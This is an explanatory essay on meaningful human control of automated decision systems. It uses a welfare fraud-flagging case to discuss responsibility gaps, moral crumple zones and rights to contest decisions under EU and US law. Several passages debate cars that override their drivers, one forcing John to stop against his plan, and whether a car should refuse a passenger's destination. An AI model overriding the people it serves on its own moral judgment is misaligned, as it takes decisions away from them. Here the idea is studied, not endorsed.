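Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with two rules. A car should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should act on the most proximal. In their example, Lucy is driving home through fog and has switched off the autopilot because she likes to drive herself. The car lets her, until it detects a wreck in her lane that she has not seen. Her intention to keep going straight now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car takes over and steers round the wreck. A second driver, John, sees the same accident and wants to drive on. His car overrides even his plan to go home and pulls over so that he can help, because it gives priority to society's rule that people must assist accident victims.

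On this view, more automation can mean more human control. In 2016 a driver died when a car in autonomous mode failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The car had responded to the driver's immediate wish to let go of the wheel, but not to the driver's plan to arrive safely. It also failed to respond when the driver was not ready to take over, although it could have slowed down and stopped at the roadside. A car that did so would have been more automated and more responsive to what the driver wanted.

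John's case is less comfortable, because the car enforces a duty against the wishes of the person inside it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this result. They say that designers could give proximal reasons priority to protect individual freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. Designers can therefore use the scale to organise the reasons, but they still have to choose which ones take priority. Distance on the scale is also a poor guide to importance. A government's savings target is more distal than a caseworker's intention to spare one family, so the target would take priority under the simple rules.

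### Tracking in the benefits case

The table arranges some of the reasons in the benefits case from proximal to distal.

| Reason | Who has it | Does the office's process respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish this file in four minutes | The caseworker | Yes, because upholding a flag takes one click |
| Spare a claimant in hardship who has done nothing wrong | The claimant, and anyone who knows the facts | Only if the caseworker happens to find the error |
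| Reduce fraud | The managers | Largely, since 400 of the 500 suspended claimants committed fraud |
| Pay people what the law entitles them to | The legislature | Not for most of the 100 claimants whom the system wrongly flags |

The office can test this with pairs of invented files. In the first pair, both files contain the same clerical mismatch, but one claimant has €4,000 in savings and the other has no savings and rent due on Friday. If the office suspends both, hardship makes no difference to its decisions. In the second pair, the wages belong to the claimant in one file and to a namesake in the other. If the office suspends both, its process does not track whether the claimant earned the wages, which is basic to deciding whether there was fraud.

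Some of the remedies are technical. The system could match tax records by identity number instead of by name, which would remove many of the mismatches. It could also use what the office already knows about a claimant's rent and children. That information would change nothing at present, because every flag leads to suspension. The office therefore also has to change how it responds to flags.

One way is to require stronger evidence when a wrongful suspension would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged claimant has committed fraud, and suppose that a wrongful suspension is *k* times as bad as leaving a fraud undetected. The expected harm of suspending is then *k*(1 − *p*), and the expected harm of continuing to pay is *p*. Suspending is better only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Since 400 out of 500 flags are right, *p* is 80% for an average flag, so suspending people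 on a flag alone makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is less than four times as bad as a missed fraud. If it is 19 times as bad for a family that would lose its home, the office needs to be more than 95% sure. Under this rule, the certainty needed rises with the hardship, as the tracking condition requires.

The office could instead keep paying everyone until it has checked with them. If checks took two weeks and the average benefit were €200 a week, the 100 innocent claimants would together keep €40,000 they were owed, and the 400 others would receive €160,000 the office would have to try to recover. The aims of reducing fraud and protecting people in hardship conflict here, and somebody has to decide between them before developers can build a system that tracks the decision.

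Changing a system's surroundings can also help keep it under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could stay under control if it had its own lane. The equivalent for the welfare office would be a law requiring employers to report wages with an identity number, so that the system rarely receives ambiguous records.

### Whose reasons, and which ones

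Suppose the welfare director knows about the namesakes but prefers the savings and changes nothing. The system then does exactly what the director wants. In the parallel military case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is in control of it and is guilty of the unlawful attack. They present meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they may belong to designers, legislators or users.

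Critics can object that the condition is then nearly empty, since almost any system responds to somebody's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the word "relevant" has moral content. People who disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons may really be disagreeing about the norms it should follow, and no definition could settle that. This reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the case of the commander, because if only morally relevant reasons count, a wish to break the laws of war should hardly be one of them.

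Herman Veluwenkamp, whose criticism Kozlovski also discusses, identifies the source of this problem. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which a person acts on, from normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action. A caseworker's motivating reason for upholding a flag may be to meet a target, while the fact that the wages belong to a namesake is a normative reason to clear the claimant, even if nobody has noticed it. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control does. People with an addiction act on motives like everyone else, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have to stop. The director's system would pass if responding to the director's motives were enough, but it fails if tracking requires responding to good reasons.

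Kozlovski objects that a system restricted to normative reasons could become overbearing. A gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to the casino, meaning to bet a child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. One answer in the literature is a "moral operational design domain", a set of explicit limits on the reasons a system may consider. The car would respond to reasons about safety and leave the destination to the passenger. A benefits system could likewise respond to reasons about entitlement and hardship, and ignore how claimants spend their money.

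Some writers on meaningful human control hope to identify who is responsible for a system by finding out whose reasons it tracks. Veluwenkamp also objects to this, because on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, the same reasons apply to everyone. The suffering of an evicted family is as much a reason for the minister as for the caseworker, so it does not identify which of them is responsible for the eviction. Veluwenkamp prefers to use the tracing condition to assign responsibility, and tracking only to judge how the system behaves.

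With that change, the normative reading suits public decisions better than the original one, because what a claimant is owed does not depend on what an official wants, and the law already supplies some of the relevant reasons. The law does not supply all of them, so an office that applies the normative reading still has to say which reasons it has adopted.

### When reasons do not settle the decision

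Even a complete list of good reasons may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, where the reasons establish neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, but for many people it would not.

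Kozlovski argues that none of the existing proposals deals with hard choices. Normative reasons often fail to settle a choice, and limiting what a system may consider still leaves hard choices within those limits. The proximity scale seems to need a number for each reason, although there may be no unit for measuring reasons. To show how artificial this would be, Kozlovski imagines software that calculates the best response to a soldiers' mutiny. The commander has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and several responses may be defensible.

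The criticism of the scale is only partly fair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio meant proximity to show how reasons relate to one another, which requires an order but no unit of measurement. But ordering reasons by distance does not determine their weight, so the scale still cannot settle a conflict between two equally distant reasons.

Kozlovski discusses three possible responses and leaves testing them to later research. Suppose a claimant really did fail to declare €600 and now has to repay it, either at €200 a month for three months or at €50 a month for a year. Repaying faster is fairer to people who declared their wages but harder on the claimant's children.

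- Precisification means choosing one exact version of a vague standard. The legislature could define hardship as having less than €50 a week left after rent. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know it.
- The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that a person can commit to one of the options and so create a new reason for it. A welfare office might commit itself to leniency towards families, although it is unclear whether software could make such a commitment on anyone's behalf.
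- The system can abstain and pass the case to a person. If hard cases are common, this makes the system much less useful.

The objection shows that tracking cannot guide every decision, but it does little to excuse the office's present system. There is no reason to take a claimant's rent money just because a stranger has the same name. Kozlovski also leaves it to further research to establish, with real cases, how common underdetermination is.

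### Many meanings and several purposes

Scott Robbins finds each word in "meaningful human control" ambiguous (summarised in Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person who has it (a trained radiologist rather than a passer-by, for example) or the things in life that people want control over. The "human" could be a designer, an operator, a government or the person about whom the system decides. The "control" may be over training data, inputs, outputs or the choice of where to use AI at all. In the benefits case, developers choose the past cases from which the system learns, the caseworker can change its outputs, and the claimant controls almost nothing.

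Robbins also notes that "human control" could mean control of the kind a human would exercise. A machine that reasoned about morality as people do might satisfy the tracking condition without any person taking part in the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracking is only one of their conditions, and that another, tracing, requires a responsible person. This reply rules out a machine in sole charge, but the tracking condition alone can still be met with very little human involvement.

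Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition, and Robbins does not try to find its true meaning. The term can still be useful. UNIDIR advised people who use it to state explicitly what is being controlled. For example, "the caseworker controls individual suspensions" and "parliament controls the use of fraud scores" are both clear, checkable claims, and one may be true while the other is false.

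Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, thinks that people who call for such control usually discuss who should have it and when, and seldom why. The article lists five purposes, which overlap with the roles that Crootof and colleagues distinguish but apply to a system's whole life, from development to its effects on the public. Each purpose affects where people should have control and what they need to know:

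- For safety and precision, tests should decide where a person is most useful. An operator may need to know only when not to trust the system.
- For responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear, but the responsible person must know enough to have a justified belief about what the system will do.
- Dignity, on most accounts, requires that a human be the last link in the chain when a system is used to kill. Similar worries arise over medical decisions and social services.
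- For democratic engagement and consent, the people affected must understand the system well enough to agree to it, reject it or challenge its results.
- For the stability of institutions, the mere appearance of control may be enough. A back-up driver might make a self-driving car no safer and still reassure pedestrians. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to have one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give their account two aims, avoiding unreasonable risks and keeping people responsible. Tracking mainly serves the first. It contributes less to dignity, because a system could respond to every relevant reason without any official having considered the person concerned. It also does not secure consent. If the welfare office made all the changes described above, a claimant in hardship would no longer lose income over a clerical mismatch, but would still have no say in which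 reasons the system tracks and no way to add one that its designers had overlooked.

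## Tracing a decision to someone who can answer for it

Even a system that responds to the right reasons will sometimes stop the wrong person's income, and that person may reasonably ask who is responsible. In some cases it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm, which is then called a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make these gaps increasingly common. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracing, their second condition for meaningful human control, partly to prevent them.

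### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts with how people treat ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in a manual what a machine will do, and by passing on this knowledge also passes control to the operator. Candles have no manual, but everyone knows how they behave, so someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

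Machines that learn while in use do not fit this pattern. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
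3. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, has more information than the supervisor or works where experts are unavailable or too expensive.
4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the shortest possible, but could not have foreseen this wait.

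Matthias accepts that harms for which nobody is to blame are not new. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician and society bears the loss. The worry is that such cases, now rare accidents, will become part of everyday life.

The argument is less convincing for the benefits case. Nobody can predict which claimants the system will wrongly flag next month, but an office that tested it could predict that there will be about 100. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. That seems too hasty. A water company that knows its pipes will make about 100 customers ill each month cannot excuse itself by saying it does not know which ones. The fourth premise also fails here, since the office could keep paying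 people until it has checked their files. The argument would be stronger if the system kept learning after the office bought it, because the office could then predict little about this year's errors from last year's test.

In a welfare office, a gap in responsibility is more likely to come from the number of people involved than from machine learning. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of people involved among the main causes of such gaps, along with the speed of AI systems and the difficulty of understanding them.

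### What tracing requires

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for individuals. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of driving safely at that moment, but is still responsible, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, it would trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to outcomes that involve several people and a machine. They require at least one person in the history of a system's design and use who:

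- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will decide responsibly how to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The same could happen in the benefits case. The vendor's developers know that the system matches wages to claimants by name, and expect caseworkers to catch the mistakes. The caseworkers know that they answer for suspensions, but believe that the system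 matches by identity number.

Tracing also places duties on people before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who fly with a collision-avoidance system. Before relying on it, pilots should check, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. A vendor that refused to tell the welfare office how its matching works would fail in this duty, and some of the responsibility for the resulting errors would trace back to it.

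Tracing a decision involves more than naming someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm. A welfare office could put one official's name on every benefit suspension and always have someone to blame, even if that official knew nothing about the system.

They are not quite consistent about how much these people must know. Their definition requires only that a person be "in the position to understand", so a manager who never opens the vendor's test report could qualify. This stops people from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant, but it does not protect claimants. Elsewhere they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not see its actions as their own. The stricter reading is better for prevention, because only someone who actually understands the system will change it.

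### The caseworker as a moral crumple zone

People may also hold the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over a system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car.

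The caseworker in the benefits case is in the same position. They can override any flag, so on paper each suspension is their decision. They miss 70 errors a month, so 840 wrongful suspensions a year are attributed to them. If a newspaper reports one, the office can truthfully say that a trained official reviewed the case, without mentioning that the official had only four minutes to do it.

A caseworker who upholds the flag without looking at the tax record has done something wrong if the record plainly belongs to someone else. But when the records contain no sign of the error, the fault lies in how the office arranged the work.

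A moral crumple zone is in one sense the opposite of a responsibility gap, because one person gets too much blame instead of nobody getting any. The two can still occur together, because when nobody clearly answers for a system, the public and the press still want someone to blame, and the person who pressed the button is the easiest to find. A rule that requires a human in the loop can put someone in that position. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, people commonly expect a human in the loop to be able to overrule the automation at any time, but shared control complicates accountability in practice.

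### Who in the benefits case meets the condition

Tracing requires a person who can answer for the decision, and four people are plausible candidates. The table covers a case in which the office has never tested its flags and the vendor has not explained how the matching works.

| Person | Do they understand the system and its effects? | Do they recognise their own responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
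| Caseworker | Only in part: they see what a suspension does to a claimant, but not why flags go wrong | Yes, perhaps for more than is fair |
| Manager | Not yet, but they could order a test and question the vendor | Only in part, if they regard wrong suspensions as the caseworker's mistakes |
| Vendor's lead developer | They know about the name matching, but may not know that a flag stops someone's income | Probably not, if the contract leaves all decisions to the office |
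| Minister | Only in outline | Formally, towards parliament |

On the strict reading, none of them currently meets the condition. The manager could meet it most easily, because the manager chose to suspend everyone the system flags and to allow four minutes for each review, and could have chosen otherwise. If the manager tested the flags, learned that one in five is wrong and accepted that the suspensions follow from these choices, each wrongful suspension would trace back to someone who could have prevented it.

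The minister needs less technical knowledge. Someone who decides whether welfare offices may suspend people based on a flag should know how often the flags are wrong and what happens to the people affected, but doesn't need to know how the software compares names. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that one always has to specify who has control and at what level. How much someone needs to understand therefore depends on which decision they must answer for.

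### Four properties that engineers can design for

The tracing condition does not specify what a developer should build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) tries to address this with four properties of systems under meaningful human control, illustrated with self-driving cars and an invented hiring system. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. A model scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and only applicants who score above the employer's threshold go on to the next round. The model learned from interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. Neither the applicants nor the employer receives an explanation of the scores.

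The system should have an explicit moral operational design domain and stay within it. Engineers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions under which a system ought to operate. A hammer can injure a person, for example, but should not be used that way. The hiring system can score a face, but its designers would have to consider whether this leaves applicants enough freedom over how they present themselves. A welfare office might decide that its system may trigger a letter to any claimant but may never stop a payment by itself. Because people disagree about morals, these boundaries will be blurred. People therefore have to be able to decide when to depart from them, and to rule out a system entirely in settings where it has no acceptable use.

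The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the task and each other's limits. In hiring, the employer may read a creativity score as a measure of how well someone produces new ideas, while the model has learned which expressions and phrases were typical of employees with good reviews. In the welfare office, a fraud flag may mean only that two records do not match, but a caseworker who reads it as evidence of lying will treat the claimant very differently.

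A third property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. An employer who approves the model's recommendations without assessing any applicants has final authority but little ability to use it. The benefits caseworker has the authority to clear all 100 wrongly flagged claimants but the ability to find only about 30 of them, and the office holds the caseworker responsible for all 100. The office could restore the balance by giving the caseworker more time and better records, or by accepting responsibility for the errors that no caseworker could have found.

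Finally, explicit links should connect what the system does with the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The forward link runs from a person to the effects of their decision. An employer who sets the passing score, for example, should realise that real applicants will be rejected because of it. The backward link runs from an outcome to the decisions behind it. After a wrongful suspension, the office's records should show who accepted matching by name, who decided that a flag stops payment, who set the four-minute limit and who upheld the flag. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may demand more than the original tracing condition, which needs only one person with the right understanding. It is also harder to use against the caseworker who upheld the flag, because the records would show three earlier decisions by other people.

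Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not say how much is enough. The list came from discussions among researchers from several disciplines and was not tested on a working system, so there is no evidence yet that following it reduces wrongful decisions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a more quantitative approach for automated driving, which scores how much meaningful control each person involved with a vehicle can exert. A welfare office could attempt something similar, although a score would still not show what level of control is acceptable.

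### Responsibility spread over many people

Critics can object that in large organisations nobody will meet the tracing condition. Suppose the tax authority sends wage records without identity numbers, so the developer matches by name. The manager relies on the vendor's accuracy figure, the minister has set a savings target, and the caseworker is in a hurry. All of them contributed to the wrongful suspension, but none could have foreseen it from what they knew. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that many interacting technologies may also be involved, which makes it even harder to find the decisions behind an outcome.

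Responsibility does not necessarily shrink as more people share it. If the manager and the developer could each have prevented the error by asking one question, both may be fully responsible for not asking it. But this does not help when nobody had reason to ask. An organisation can reduce that problem by giving one person the task of understanding the whole process and the power to stop it. Without that power, an "AI responsibility officer" would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little ability to prevent.

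Chin and colleagues hold that groups as well as individuals can be in control. A ministry, an office and a vendor might together control a system that no single employee understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not accept this as tracing, since they require at least one individual who understands the system. Their stricter requirement is useful in practice because somebody has to notice when the parts of the process do not fit together.

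### Legal responsibility without control

The law can close some gaps without establishing that anyone had control. Under strict liability, a person or organisation must pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Parliament could require the welfare office to repay the benefits withheld in every wrongful suspension and add €500 in compensation. At 70 wrongful suspensions a month, the office would pay €35,000 a month in compensation, much more than the cost of the roughly one full-time post it would need to spend 20 minutes on each flag. The office would then have a reason to improve its reviews even if nobody could say who was responsible for a particular error.

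Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that some forms of legal responsibility need only a causal connection. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair and may be hard for courts to enforce. This warning applies much more to prosecuting a caseworker than to making an office pay compensation.

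Liability without control is therefore a good way to compensate claimants, but a poor substitute for tracing. The office might treat €35,000 a month as a running cost, especially since taxpayers fund it. Claimants who never discover the error would receive nothing. The office could also pay every claim without anyone learning why the errors occur.

### Eggert's criticism of meaningful human control

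In *Rethinking ‘Meaningful Human Control’*, a chapter on lethal autonomous weapons, Eggert (2024) argues that meaningful human control achieves less than its supporters expect. Eggert uses the term to mean direct control in real time. Human Rights Watch claimed in 2016 that such control would help weapons comply with the law, protect human dignity and promote accountability. Eggert finds that each claim holds only in part.

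The compliance problem is that a weapon may be unable to follow the laws of war, for example because it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. A human could prevent some violations, but Eggert points out that those laws permit many killings that are morally wrong. So we have to establish which principles a weapon should follow before asking whether human control makes it follow them. A welfare office has a milder version of the problem, since a caseworker might ensure that every suspension of benefits complies with a harsh statute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their tracking condition covers moral reasons as well as legal ones. This answers the objection that human control only makes decisions legal, but somebody still has to choose the moral reasons.

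The dignity problem is the worry that it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. Eggert replies that people are capable of extreme cruelty, so a human decision does not guarantee respect for the victim. People who raise this worry may really value the human capacity to understand the gravity of killing and to feel guilt or regret afterwards. Tracing preserves some of this, since it requires someone who understands that others may justifiably resent them. But if a machine would kill fewer innocent people, one has to weigh that capacity for regret against the lives saved.

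Eggert separates punishment from compensation. Punishing a person is fair only if that person is morally responsible. Compensation does not depend on this, since states may owe reparations for historical injustices even after everyone who committed them has died. A responsibility gap therefore matters less if the aim is to help victims. Eggert thinks the contribution of control is to turn a harm that a machine causes into a human failure to prevent it. An operator who could and should have stopped an attack is responsible for letting it happen.

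If applied carelessly to the benefits case, this would make every missed error the caseworker's omission and so recreate the moral crumple zone. Eggert guards against this with the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. The caseworker is responsible for failing to correct errors they could have found in four minutes, and the manager is responsible for failing to allow more time.

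Eggert also sees a conflict between control and autonomy. If weapons are useful because they act faster than people, a person who can stop every wrongful attack will remove much of that advantage. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people who limit a weapon's targets and operation in advance can keep responsibility clear without supervising each attack. Eggert responds to arguments of this kind that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary.

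A welfare office has less reason to choose between setting limits in advance and checking a file before it stops a payment, because it can do both. Eggert wants to keep meaningful human control but stop treating it as the solution to every problem. Even if the manager understood the system and accepted responsibility for every wrongful suspension, a claimant might have no way to reach the manager or make the office review the case.

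## The right to contest a decision and have it reviewed

A right to contest gives the person a decision is about the legal power to challenge it and have it reconsidered. The office that made the decision must respond regardless of who caused the error, so the claimant does not have to find the manager responsible for the system. The claimant also decides whether to use the right, whereas the office decides who oversees the system and how.

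### Explanation, correction and human review

Laws often offer explanation, correction of data and human review alongside a right to contest, but a claimant can have any of these without that right. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes explanation from contest by the question each answers. An explanation covers why an organisation reached a decision, and the organisation chooses what to include. Contest concerns whether the decision was correct, and the person affected directs the inquiry. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of a kind, but cannot check the score or produce evidence against it.

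Correcting a record does not necessarily change the decision based on it. If the tax authority removes a namesake's wages from a claimant's file, the suspension can continue until somebody decides the case again. A claimant may also want to contest a decision that used accurate data, such as the €3,000 that relatives sent for a funeral.

Human review means that a person looks at the decision. The caseworker in the benefits case reviews all 500 flags, without any claimant requesting a review or giving their side.

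### The steps of a challenge

Claimants first have to know that there is a decision and that they can challenge it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, a 2025 article on how people challenge AI systems, describes a procedure that gives separate notice of each. Michigan's MIDAS system failed at this step because many people never saw its questionnaires.

The reasons must be specific enough for the claimant to answer. A claimant who is told "your records do not match" doesn't know what to dispute, but one who is told "the tax authority recorded €900 in wages from a bakery in March" can reply that they have never worked in a bakery. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers should study how explanations relate to the right to contest instead of treating them as ends in themselves.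 On this view, explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. A claimant would need that information to object to the use of fraud scores in general.

The claimant then needs a chance to present new facts, and who has to prove what also matters. A claimant will find it hard to prove they never worked somewhere, but the office can easily ask the bakery for its employee's identity number. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden of proof on the organisation that operates the system.

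A reviewer must be able to look beyond the score and reverse the suspension. The reviewer should preferably be a different caseworker, since the first one has already upheld the flag. Stewart warns that even with such a reviewer, an appeal can fail if there are no published criteria for success. The office must also provide a remedy, which should include restoring the payment, paying the arrears and correcting its records so that the system does not flag the claimant again next month.

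A failure at any step blocks the whole challenge, so losses compound. If 80% of the wrongly suspended claimants who reached each of the five steps (notice, reasons, new facts, review and remedy) got through it, only about 33% would get a remedy.

### Article 22(3) and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

When a deployer makes a solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Since the article lists these separately, an employee's second look at the file probably does not by itself satisfy the right to contest. The article sets no deadline for an answer and no qualifications for the reviewer.

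A welfare office would normally need a law that authorises its system, and Article 22 requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect people. A recital adds that the safeguards should in any case include a right to challenge the decision, but the national legislature decides the details.

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on what deployers must explain to someone who wants to contest a decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough, but the information it later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment, and the agency replied that the logic was a trade secret.

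In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treats explanation mainly as a means to contest automated decisions. People must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they challenge it, so they have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the deployer "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

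For a benefits claimant, such an explanation could be one sentence: "Without the wages recorded in March, the system would not have flagged your claim." The claimant would immediately see the namesake error. But many other changes might also have prevented the flag, and if the office mentioned only one of those, its explanation could be true without helping the claimant.

CK also wanted to know whether the agency's explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that checking it would require the formula, the values assigned to CK and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The EU judges did not give her automatic access to this information. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically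 refuse access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A regulator or court can therefore check the explanation, but the person affected may have to trust its conclusion.

Stewart proposes to close this gap with "counterfactual interrogation rights". People could submit changed data to the system and observe whether the outcome changes, without seeing how the model works. The person affected would choose which variations to test, whereas the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets the company choose which ones to describe. One objection is that people committing fraud could use the tests to learn how to avoid being flagged. Stewart would let only licensed representatives run tests in high-risk fields, which reduces the danger but requires claimants to find a representative first.

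### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies to nearly all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, when a significant decision is based on the system's output and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

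The right applies even when a decision is not fully automated. A benefits claimant could use it even if the caseworker's review were substantial enough that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover the suspension. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, notes that the new right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but not a right to contest the decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* overstates the article by presenting it as an extension of contestation rights to partly automated decisions. Even with a perfect explanation, a claimant still needs another law that obliges the office to reconsider. Consumer groups want to strengthen the article through guidelines. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that deployers provide explanations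 proactively, and that people be able to complain if a deployer does not comply. Such a complaint would get the claimant an explanation, but would not reverse a wrong decision.

It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading, people have had the right since August. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a deployer could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

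### Due process in the United States

In the United States, the constitutional requirement of due process gives people a right to contest government decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a report on a January 2024 workshop about AI in government, explains that agencies must give people understandable notice and an opportunity to object for a wide range of decisions. This duty applies even when a system makes only part of the decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Due process does not bind private lenders or employers, which fall under narrower laws such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies to disclose adverse decisions and handle disputes.

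Courts have reached different results when a system was secret. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) recounts a case from Houston, where teachers lost their contracts because of an algorithm's performance scores. The company behind the algorithm treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets. Seven teachers and their union successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge their dismissal without more information. In 2016, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, although the defendant could not verify his score.

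Pursuit also raises the question of how a person can challenge a decision when the algorithm did exactly what its developers programmed it to do. The workshop's answer is that the legal standard stays the same when an agency automates. If the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", applicants must be able to prove that necessity with facts that the system never considered. Likewise, a benefits reviewer should ask whether the claimant had undeclared earnings, rather than whether the system calculated the fraud score correctly, because a correctly calculated score could still leave an innocent person without an income.

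### Four types of contestation right

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify rights to contest along two dimensions. The first is how much of the procedure the law specifies in advance. A contestation rule sets out details such as the notice, the form of a complaint and the deadlines, while a contestation standard establishes only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it later. The second is whether the law provides only a process for contesting, which makes the right procedural, or also specific grounds for a challenge, which makes it substantive. The table shows how each type might look in a benefits law.

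| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The office must announce a suspension within two days and answer objections within 14 | The same deadlines apply, and the office must restore the payment if the wages belong to another identity number |
| Standard | Claimants may contest a suspension | Claimants may contest a suspension that causes disproportionate hardship |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR is closest to a procedural standard. This makes it flexible enough to cover both a bank and a delivery platform, but it lets the deployer design the process for challenging its own decisions. Kaminski, quoted by Pursuit, questions whether a company whose interests differ from its users' can provide adequate process. A procedural rule is easier to enforce, but an office could meet a 14-day deadline by rejecting every objection. The substantive rule gives the claimant with a namesake the strongest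 position, though it doesn't cover errors the legislature did not foresee.

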